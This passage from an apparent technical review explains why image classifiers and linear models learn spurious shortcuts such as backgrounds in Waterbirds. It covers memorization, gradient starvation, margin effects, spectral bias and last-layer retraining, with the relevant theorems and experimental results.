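$$\tilde\lambda \approx \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 400}{2{,}000} = 0.04 .$$

The paper gives about 0.05, and the model's measured $\mathcal C$ was clearly positive. For a nearly linear function with a ratio of about 0.01, the effective penalty is ten times smaller, and $\mathcal C$ was close to zero.

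Without an explicit penalty, the second term in the brackets vanishes, and the remaining expression does not depend on $p$. Once the width is far larger than the number of examples, widening the model further therefore doesn't change its reliance on the shortcut. Adding data does change it, because doubling $n$ at the same $d$ halves the hidden penalty. With an explicit penalty, extra width weakens that penalty's contribution, which can raise or lower $\mathcal C$ depending on which side of the peak of $\mathcal C$ the model starts.

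This result compares very wide random features models with linear regression on plentiful data, so it doesn't show what happens as a model grows. In the regime it covers, where $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, the wide model also makes essentially linear predictions, while a CNN learns its own features and can make much more complex predictions. Still, the analysis shows that overparametrization can lead to shortcut use under an ordinary loss, without reweighting or a rare group.

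### Signs of memorization in trained CNNs

If shortcut learning in CNNs depends on memorizing the exceptions, trained networks should show signs of that memorization. Bayat and colleagues looked for it using *self-influence*, which is how much the predicted probability of an image's correct label drops if the image is left out of training. They approximated self-influence because retraining a network once per image would take too long. In a network trained the standard way on Waterbirds, birds on mismatched backgrounds had higher self-influence than birds on matching ones.

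Memorization predicts this difference, but the rarity of these images would also produce some of it. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so each one would probably affect the network more than a typical landbird on land would, even if the network were learning a sound rule.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examines where in a network the memorization takes place. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off up to three of its channels (a channel is the output of one filter). They chose either the channels to which a group's loss was most sensitive or those with the largest weights. This changed the training accuracy of a minority group by up to 11.96 percentage points, but that of a majority group by at most 2.15. The sensitive channels were spread over several layers,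 including early ones.

Turning the channels off lowered accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable. The channels therefore seem to hold something specific to the training examples. Minority examples probably lie closer to the decision boundary, so almost any damage to the network might affect them more, but general damage should have affected the test images too.

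However, the network was far from memorizing all its training data. It correctly classified only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land in training, compared with 36% and 57% in testing. Most of its error on landbirds on water was therefore already present in training. You and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the network, so their experiment can't show whether larger networks memorize more.

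### Larger networks with standard training

Most practitioners don't have group labels, so they can't reweight the groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested how model size affects performance in that situation. They varied the depth of ResNet and VGG networks and the width of ResNet-18 and MobileNet, a CNN designed for phones. They trained the networks on Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, the second of which was detecting lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and all were trained until they fitted nearly all the training data.

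Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. Networks trained from random weights had about the same worst-group error at every size. For pretrained networks, size made little difference on CelebA, but on Waterbirds the error fell steadily as networks grew. ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than ResNet-18's. The researchers advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable.

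These results are compatible with the 2020 results, because in both studies standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy regardless of network size. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.47% on Waterbirds and 58.41% on the blond-hair task. When a small network already misclassifies most of a group, a larger one has little room to do worse.

The improvement on Waterbirds may also come from pretraining more than from size. A larger network usually learns better features from ImageNet, so ResNet-152 starts with more useful features for recognizing birds as well as more parameters. Pretraining can therefore make the bird easier to detect before the network is trained on any images with mismatched backgrounds. If size alone were responsible, the networks trained from random weights should have improved too.

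Differences in training can affect worst-group accuracy more than model size does. With standard training on Waterbirds, You and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 36%, Pham and colleagues 39%, and Sagawa and colleagues 60% in 2019, while Bayat and colleagues list 73% when group labels guide the choice of the final model. The studies vary in length of training, penalties and the rule for choosing the final model. A trend with model size is therefore informative only within one study that holds these choices fixed, and even then the trend may depend on which settings the researchers chose.

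LaBonte and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with newer models. Larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst group, but only when the researchers also balanced the classes in a way that suited the dataset. In some other cases, more parameters made performance worse.

### Which claim about size holds under which training

| Training | Effect of more parameters on the worst group | Source |
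|---|---|---|
| Standard, from random weights | Little change from a poor result | Sagawa and colleagues, Pham and colleagues |
| Standard, from pretrained weights | Better on Waterbirds, little change on CelebA | Pham and colleagues |
| Groups reweighted, zero training error allowed | Worse | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Groups reweighted, strong penalty on weights | Worse on CelebA, apparently better on Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues |
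| Balanced groups after discarding data | Better | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Pretrained, classes balanced to suit the data | Generally better | LaBonte and colleagues |

The evidence suggests that whether more parameters make shortcuts worse depends on the training method. Some methods protect rare groups by penalizing errors on them more heavily. A network with enough parameters to memorize those groups can avoid the penalty without learning the core feature, so extra parameters do harm. Extra parameters help when the method instead makes exceptions to the shortcut common, because there are then too many to memorize easily.

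A smaller network is therefore unlikely to help a hospital that has never identified the shortcut its network uses. The hospital can't reweight groups it hasn't labelled, and small networks also failed on rare groups under standard training. A hospital with group labels can still use a large network, as long as it balances the groups or stops the network from fitting every training image.

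## Why gradient descent learns the easy feature first and neglects the other

Memorization lets a network keep a shortcut without making errors on its training images, but it doesn't explain why the network learned the shortcut before the core feature. A linear model with two features is enough to show why this happens.

### Two perfect features of different size

Suppose every training example has a large feature, which is 3 for the positive class and −3 for the negative class, and a small feature, which is 1 or −1. Both predict the label perfectly. The model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so every example has the same margin, $m = 3w_1 + w_2$, and the model gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

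$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is always three times $w_2$. The large feature therefore contributes 90% of the margin, nine times as much as the small one. The regression example with inputs 1 and 3 gave the same split.

The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when the margin reaches 5, so learning has nearly stopped by then. Going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 takes more than 140 times as long as reaching 5 did.

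At a margin of 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If a new example has the small feature but not the large one, the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.62. If the two features conflict, the score is $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$ in favour of the large one, and the model gives the label indicated by that feature a probability of 0.98.

The large feature also slows learning of the small one. A model trained on the small feature alone would reach a probability of 0.99 at $t \approx 103$. After the same training time with both features, the model gives a probability of 0.67 from the small feature alone.

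Any loss that depends only on the margin would give the same 90%. No training example separates the two features, so every step moves the weights by a multiple of $(3, 1)$.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term *gradient starvation* for this effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their version, the features differ in frequency instead of size. One appears in every example of a class and the other in only some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient available for learning the rare one.

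*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, generalizes the idea. Their demonstration uses two classes of points in a plane, arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, penalties on the weights and a different optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

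For the theory, they treat a very wide network as linear in its parameters, the same approximation that underlies the neural tangent kernel. Its outputs on the training set are then $\hat y = \Phi\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the parameters and each row of $\Phi$ describes how one example's output responds to them. They multiply each row by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and factorize the result:

$$Y\Phi = U S V^\top .$$

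This is a singular value decomposition, which splits the data into directions at right angles to one another. Each row of $V^\top$ is a "feature", the matching number $s_j$ on the diagonal of $S$ is its *strength*, and column $j$ of $U$ records how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response to the features is $z = U^\top Y\hat y$. If $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

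$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0 ,$$

which means that making $i$ stronger leaves $j$ less well learned.

Their Theorem 2 proves that this happens with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the examples, under the logistic loss with a penalty on the weights. The overlap is essential because if each example contained just one of the features, learning one wouldn't affect the other. When an example contains both, learning the strong feature raises the example's margin, which reduces the gradient it contributes for learning the weak one. With squared-error loss, by contrast, such a network learns each direction at its own rate, regardless of the others.

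A feature in this sense isn't necessarily something a person would name. In the example with sizes 3 and 1, every row of $Y\Phi$ is $(3,1)$, so the decomposition has only one feature, a mixture of the two, and there is no starvation under the formal definition. A feature's strength depends on both its size and how common it is. A feature of size 1 in 100 examples is as strong as one of size 10 in a single example, provided neither overlaps with any other feature.

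Pezeshki and colleagues used the theory to derive *spectral decoupling*, a remedy that replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the squared outputs. Making the network more confident about a feature it has already learned then does little to lower the loss, so the network is more likely to learn another. They tested this on coloured digits, where the colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with the penalty.

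When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so the penalty hadn't stopped the network from learning the colour. It had made the network less confident in the colour and allowed it to learn the digits' shapes too. The theory predicts this, but the test is a poor model of two equally good features because colour was the better predictor during training. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. They also chose the training settings by looking at the test data.

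On the blond-hair task in CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered its average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. This variant has four settings, two for each class, and the researchers chose the values that gave the best worst-group result. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the imbalance between the classes.

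Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature also works on new data, neglecting the weaker ones protects the network from fitting accidental patterns. Starvation does harm when the dominant feature fails and the network has learned nothing to replace it.

### What exceptions change

Most shortcuts in photographs have exceptions, such as the 50 mismatched birds, and in a linear model even a few exceptions can completely change the outcome. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from a minimal case in which the core feature always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The shortcut equals the label in a share $p$ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest.

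If the weights on the two features are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the margin is $w_c + w_s$ on majority examples and $w_c - w_s$ on minority ones. The smallest weights that give both groups a margin of at least 1 are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, the *max-margin* solution. If some linear model classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns a linear model towards this solution. In the long run, the shortcut should therefore have a negligible effect on the model's predictions, even if only one example in a thousand contradicts it.

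Trained models use shortcuts even in tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons, which they call *statistical skew* and *geometric skew*.

Statistical skew comes from stopping too early. At the start of training all margins are near zero, so every example has the same influence and the majority outvotes the minority. The first steps therefore give the shortcut a positive weight, and later training removes its influence extremely slowly. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which resembles the logistic loss at large margins, the minimal case has an exact solution:

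$$w_s = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_c = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)\,(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

The weight on the shortcut settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.47 if the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples. The weight on the core feature keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. At $t = 1{,}000$ the shortcut's weight is 24% of the core feature's, and at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is still 11%. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that reliance on the shortcut fades at this logarithmic rate in a wider class of linear tasks, and that it fades more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label.

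In the minimal case this does little harm, because the core feature's weight is larger and the model still classifies every mismatched example correctly. At $t = 1{,}000$, it would misclassify them only if the shortcut were more than four times as large in the test data.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't move any of the points that a boundary has to separate, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Yet the networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the shortcut was a coloured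 line.

Duplicating an image gives it more weight in the loss, so the experiment qualifies the earlier point that example weights stop mattering once a model fits every example. That point holds in the limit of infinite training, but a real training run can end long before its early effects have disappeared.

Geometric skew affects the max-margin solution itself, so longer training doesn't remove it. It arises because photographs within a class differ far more than the points in the minimal case. The researchers fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits, without any shortcut, and found that fitting more training examples required larger weights. They suspect, but don't prove, that this is because a larger sample contains more rare and difficult examples.

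A small minority group can therefore be classified with much smaller weights than the whole training set. If the model uses the shortcut for the majority, its other weights only have to be large enough for the minority. Let $r$ be the length of the smallest weight vector that classifies the minority by the core features, divided by the length needed for all the examples. With a shortcut of $+1$ or $-1$ and a required margin of 1, their Theorem 1 gives

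$$1 - 2\sqrt r \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac1r - 1 .$$

If $r = 0.01$, the shortcut has a weight of at least 0.8, and reversing the shortcut lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6. If $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11. For $r$ between 0.25 and 0.5, the bounds allow both no reliance on the shortcut and a weight of 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues extend this reasoning informally to a case with no visible shortcut. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a ResNet lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They trace the loss to a correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels.

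### When a large margin favours the shortcut

A positive weight on the shortcut may be harmless if the core feature's weight is larger. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, therefore looked for conditions under which a linear model depends *more* on the shortcut than on a perfect core feature. Their inputs have the form

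$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,],$$

where $y$ is the label and core feature, $z$ is a shortcut that matches it 90% of the time, $B$ makes the shortcut larger, and $\delta$ is random noise.

A linear model trained on 1,000 examples, with $B = 10$ and 300 input numbers per example, classified all the training examples correctly. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even though the label itself was one of the inputs. It was right on about 90% of new examples whose shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those whose shortcut didn't.

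This model had fewer parameters than training examples and couldn't have fitted 1,000 random labels. It still fitted the training set by using the shortcut for the 900 or so majority examples and the noise to memorize the exceptions. Shortcut learning of this kind therefore requires enough spare parameters to memorize the exceptions, which can be far fewer than it would take to memorize the whole training set.

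The reason is again that the max-margin solution has the smallest weights. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 examples are mismatched. A model that uses only the core feature has a sum of squared weights of 1. A model can instead get 0.875 of the margin on majority examples from the shortcut and 0.125 from the core feature, and memorize the 10 exceptions. If overlaps between the noise vectors are negligible, its squared weights sum to only about 0.13, because the large shortcut needs little weight and so does memorizing ten examples with almost 300 noise features.

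Theorem 1 in Puli and colleagues' paper makes this rigorous. If there are few enough mismatched examples relative to the number of input dimensions, and $B$ is large enough, then with high probability the max-margin model relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new mismatched examples is at most 50%. A corollary covers models with fewer parameters than examples.

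The core feature can give every example the same margin, unlike the shortcut, which raises the margin of majority examples and lowers that of minority ones. Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear model with fewer parameters than examples has the same margin on all of them, it uses only the core feature. With more parameters than examples, the model can also use noise to even out the margins, so the guarantee no longer holds.

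Their remedy, *margin control*, uses a loss that falls as the margin grows up to some point and then rises. They propose four such losses, including the output penalty from *Gradient Starvation*, for which they offer a different explanation. They show that their linear task violates an assumption in the theory behind the penalty, yet the penalty works there too.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two training runs. The researchers used group labels on held-out images to choose the training settings for the first two rows, but had no group labels for the last two.

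| Dataset | Standard loss | Four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, group labels for choosing settings | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds, group labels for choosing settings | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA, no group labels | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds, no group labels | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |

All four losses did better than the standard one on both datasets, which supports the idea that unequal margins matter. But there were only two runs, and the new losses had separate settings for each class, so they may also have compensated for unequal class sizes. With the standard loss on CelebA, adjusting only the learning rate and the penalty on the weights changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think high values of both keep margins from growing too far apart, so ordinary training sometimes has a similar effect to their method.

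Margin control only helps when some training examples are exceptions to the shortcut. In the example with features of size 3 and 1, all the margins are already equal, so margin control would leave the larger feature's 90% share unchanged.

### Are linear models biased towards shortcuts?

Puli and colleagues found that linear models relied strongly on a shortcut, while Hermann and colleagues called them "relatively unbiased". Both results can be correct because the two groups measured different quantities on different kinds of data.

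| Work | Core feature | What counts as bias | Result for linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | Right 90% of the time | More reliance on the shortcut than the best classifier has | Little bias |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Perfect | Any weight on the shortcut | Biased if the data are skewed |
| Puli and colleagues | Perfect | More reliance on the shortcut than on the core feature | Biased if exceptions are few and the shortcut is large |

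In Hermann and colleagues' data, the best classifier uses both features. A linear model that relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does has zero bias by their measure, but Nagarajan and colleagues would count its weight on the shortcut as a failure.

The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In Puli and colleagues' task, the best classifier ignores the shortcut, so their model would count as biased by Hermann and colleagues' measure too. The data explain the rest, because the size of a feature biases a linear model only when several solutions fit the training data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the classes overlap, so the loss has a definite minimum close to the best classifier. In Puli and colleagues' task, many linear models classify every training example correctly, and the algorithm's tendency toward small weights determines which one it learns.

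### Simple functions before complicated ones

In the linear examples, one feature is easier than another only because it is larger or more common. In networks with hidden layers, how soon a function is learned also depends on its complexity. One measure of complexity is frequency, which is how rapidly the function's output goes up and down as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to reproduce sums of waves, and the networks fitted the low-frequency waves first even when the high-frequency ones were larger. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues explain this tendency, called *spectral bias*, for very wide networks by the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, which are larger for simpler functions when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. *Principal Components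 Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) reports the same order in a small VGG-style CNN, whose decision boundary had only broad curves early in training and acquired finer ones later.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the bias isn't confined to artificial waves. But it doesn't imply that CNNs prefer broad shapes to fine textures, because it concerns the frequency of the function a network computes, not the frequency of patterns in the image. Fine fur, for example, is a high-frequency pattern, yet a classifier that simply adds up the amount of fur computes a smooth function of the image.

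Puli and colleagues object that a preference for simple functions explains only the start of training. After learning the simple feature, a network might still learn the better one, so a theory of lasting shortcuts also has to explain what prevents this.

### A linear shortcut against XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a network through both stages in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is positive when the first two numbers differ. This is XOR, the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, called the minority group. The other numbers are random.

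The network has one hidden layer of $p$ ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \frac1p \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

Four hidden units can compute XOR exactly, so the network has enough capacity. Training minimizes the logistic loss over both layers, and the hidden units can learn new features, which they couldn't do under the kernel approximation. Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorize the exceptions, and memorization can't explain its failure. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

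*Phase Ia* lasts only about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps. A hidden unit helps the network follow the shortcut if its weight on $x_3$ has the same sign as its output weight $a_j$. These signs often differ at random initialization, and in this phase the weight on $x_3$ changes sign where needed to match $a_j$.

*Phase Ib* lasts about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, and by the end the network's answer is $x_3$ on nearly every input. The weights for XOR grow at a similar exponential rate, but the initial push is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts anything by itself. For $d = 10{,}000$, that is a factor of 100.

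*Phase II* takes up most of the training. Typical majority examples now have a margin of about $\bar\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of about $-\bar\gamma$. The weight on the shortcut changes at each step by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\, w_3 \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

As $\bar\gamma$ grows, the bracket shrinks and the shortcut's growth slows. The XOR weights also grow more slowly, at a rate roughly proportional to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. This resembles gradient starvation, since the majority examples are nearly all of the data and contribute almost no gradient once the shortcut has classified them. Each minority example still has a large loss, but there are too few to add much to the total gradient.

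Theorem 3.2 describes the outcome. After a number of steps of order $\log(d)/\eta$, or slightly fewer with larger starting weights, the following holds with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for some large constant $C$:

$$\text{accuracy on the majority} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy on the minority} \le d^{-C} .$$

As $d$ grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. Margalit Glasgow had shown earlier that, without the shortcut, a network of this kind would learn XOR in about the same number of steps.

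The theorem requires the minority share to vanish as the inputs get longer, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. It also limits the width, learning rate, batch size and size of the starting weights. It describes the network at one point in training, so it doesn't prove that the network would never learn XOR if training continued.

### If the minority share stays constant

Only the analysis of phase II needs a vanishing minority. With a constant share, the bracket in the formula above reaches zero when

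$$\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} .$$

If the shortcut is wrong for a minority of 5% of the examples, the margin is 2.94. The network then gives the label indicated by the shortcut a probability of 95%, which is how often the shortcut is right. More confidence in the shortcut would not reduce the loss, so the margin stops growing and the examples keep producing a gradient from which the network can learn XOR.

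LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for an idealized version with a single hidden unit, in which the weight for XOR grows at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} .$$

The rate is 0.28 with a 5% minority and 0.014 with a 0.1% minority, so XOR would take roughly twenty times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case.

Their simulations of the full network, with 100 inputs, agree with this account. When the minority was large enough, the weights on the shortcut rose and then fell, and several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, with some hidden units specialized in XOR while others still responded to the shortcut, $x_3$. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, since they have no proof for a network with many units.

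The linear model that Bayat and colleagues studied behaved similarly, coming to rely on the core feature as long as it couldn't memorize the exceptions. This suggests that the hopeful result depends on training with fresh batches. A CNN usually trains on the same photographs many times and has enough parameters to memorize the mismatched ones. The loss on those photographs can then disappear before the network has learned the core feature.

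### Convolution, depth and natural images

The XOR theorem covers a two-layer fully connected network with inputs of $+1$ and $-1$, one core feature and one shortcut. The theorems about skews and margins are for linear models, and the gradient starvation theorem applies to networks that behave as if linear in their parameters. None of these settings includes filters that slide across an image or pooling that discards position, so the theorems can't predict which of two image features a CNN will learn more easily.

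*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a CNN with only two layers. The network cubes each filter's response when computing its score, so a filter that already responds slightly more to the shortcut gets a growing advantage. The paper proves that the network learns the shortcut rapidly while its response to the core feature hardly changes, so convolution alone doesn't prevent this neglect. But the inputs are still artificial, and the researchers specify the core feature, shortcut and noise separately.

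Depth is harder to include in the theory because each layer's features depend on what the layers below have learned. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut, and none of these theorems explains why.

Experiments on photographs show that some predictions carry over to deep CNNs. Duplicating majority images made a ResNet rely more on a coloured line, and limiting the margins improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds. These experiments don't establish how much each mechanism contributes, because an ordinary training run can involve all of them. For example, a water background may be large, common and simple to recognize, and the few waterbirds on land may be easy to memorize. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the failures even in their simplest tasks, and they leave open whether a single remedy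 could address all the failures.

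## What changes when the data, the architecture or the training is changed

Several mechanisms can lead a network to the same shortcut, and the remedy depends on which one is responsible. Adjusting the last layer should be enough if the network learned the core feature but gave it too little weight, but it can't bring back a core feature that training suppressed. Changing one part of the training at a time can therefore test an explanation as well as a remedy.

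### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks that had already had standard training and replaced the last layer, keeping the others frozen. They fitted the new layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. The new layer is a linear classifier, so it trains in minutes.

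With a ResNet-50, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the blond-hair task in CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both tasks. The frozen layers must therefore have contained most of the information needed to recognize the bird or the hair.

The researchers also used images of birds against a plain grey background to test networks that still had their original last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three versions of the Waterbirds training set.

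| Training images with a matching background | Test on birds with backgrounds | Test on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognized birds about equally well when there was no background to mislead them. A network's score for a photograph was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the earlier example of a network that adds up points for a cat's fur and its shape.

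But these networks had trained on ImageNet first. In the version where every background matched, nothing in the training set distinguished the bird from its background, so the network's ability to recognize birds probably came in large part from ImageNet.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, without pretraining. They used paired images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or a one at the top as the shortcut and a harder image below as the core feature. When the top digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% on its worst group. Training a new last layer gave high accuracy if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the top digit did not match the label in just 1% of the training images, the network with a new last layer did almost as well on all three tasks as a network trained on the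 core feature alone.

Shah and colleagues had tested only perfect shortcuts, so the two sets of results are compatible. Training can suppress a core feature if the feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the shortcut has no exceptions. If the shortcut has a few exceptions, the network seems to learn the core feature but give it too little weight. Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear classifier can extract some features even from an untrained network, so "learn" may be slightly too strong. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline, however, and concluded that training had contributed more than an untrained network provides.

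### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage is removed by replacing the last layer. If the fault lay entirely in that layer, replacing it would remove all of the damage. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the cue was unrelated to the label, and a skewed version, in which the cue almost always matched the label. They then divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer.

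In one experiment, two networks were trained side by side from the same starting weights to isolate the effect of the final layer. One learned only from skewed images. The other used the same first five blocks, but its final layer learned from clean versions of those images. The two final layers therefore differed only in their training data.

A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error of 2.1% on clean Waterbirds test images after training on clean images, and 18.2% after training on skewed ones. Retraining only the final layer of the second network on clean images removed 67% of the difference, leaving an error of about 7.4%. Across four architectures and three datasets, with the strongest correlations, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the lost accuracy.

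Tsoy and Konstantinov call this loss "forgetting" of core features and conclude that shortcut learning is distributed throughout the network. "Forgetting" is misleading for the final layer, which only assigns weights to features that earlier layers compute. Their measurements therefore show that most of the damage is in the final layer, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues, and that a smaller part is in the features themselves.

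The reverse experiment combined a final layer trained on skewed images with earlier blocks trained on clean ones. The final layer accounted for less than 1% of the lost accuracy on Waterbirds and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a digit blended into one corner, but for up to 17.5% on CelebA. A final layer can thus learn a shortcut only if the earlier blocks make the cue easy to use.

In the three CNNs, the fourth block contributed most to the cue's influence when the cue was the digit in the corner, and the fifth block contributed most when it was gender in CelebA. A remedy that freezes or retrains particular layers may therefore work for one shortcut but not for another.

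### Preferences that come with a pretrained network

Retraining only the last layer reduces a network's preference for texture less than training the whole network does. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fitted a new last layer to stylized images, in which texture no longer indicates the class. The network's shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on stylized images gave a shape bias of 81.4%.

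The new last layer was trained on more than a million stylized images, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the layers below represent texture in more detail than shape. If only the last layer of a pretrained network is retrained for a new task, the network will therefore keep much of its preference for texture.

Later training can also undo a shift in preference from texture to shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylized and ordinary images together, then on ordinary photographs alone. Kirichenko and colleagues report that its shape bias was only 20.5%, slightly lower than that of a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Yet it was more accurate than that network on photographs, corrupted images and artistic renderings of objects. It probably learned better shape features in the first stage and came to rely more on texture in the second.

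The last layer matters more for reliance on backgrounds. A classifier fitted to ImageNet features scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on objects with random backgrounds, so the network already had the features needed to recognize the objects. Fitting the last layer to images with random backgrounds significantly improved accuracy on both kinds of image, but slightly lowered it on the original photographs, where the background is informative.

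### More data of the same kind

Collecting more data is a common response to poor generalization. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when it should help with shortcuts. They treat a trained network as the shortest description of its training labels, which has two parts. The first describes the rule, and the second corrects the rule's mistakes. If a rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe and leaves an average of $c(p)$ bits per label to correct, the total for $N$ examples is

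$$L(p) + N\,c(p) .$$

A simple shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $c$, so it gives the shorter description when there are few examples. If the core feature predicts better, it takes over at

$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{core}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{c(\text{shortcut}) - c(\text{core})} .$$

Suppose the core feature predicts the label perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 75% of the time, each label still takes 0.81 bits to encode, and the switch to the core feature comes at about 1,200 examples. The switch takes about 3,500 examples if the shortcut is right 95% of the time and about 12,400 if it is right 99% of the time. If the shortcut is the better predictor, as in the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues, adding examples never causes the switch.

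Marty and colleagues estimated how long a rule's description is from how quickly networks learned the rule. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra bits that the predictions required before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

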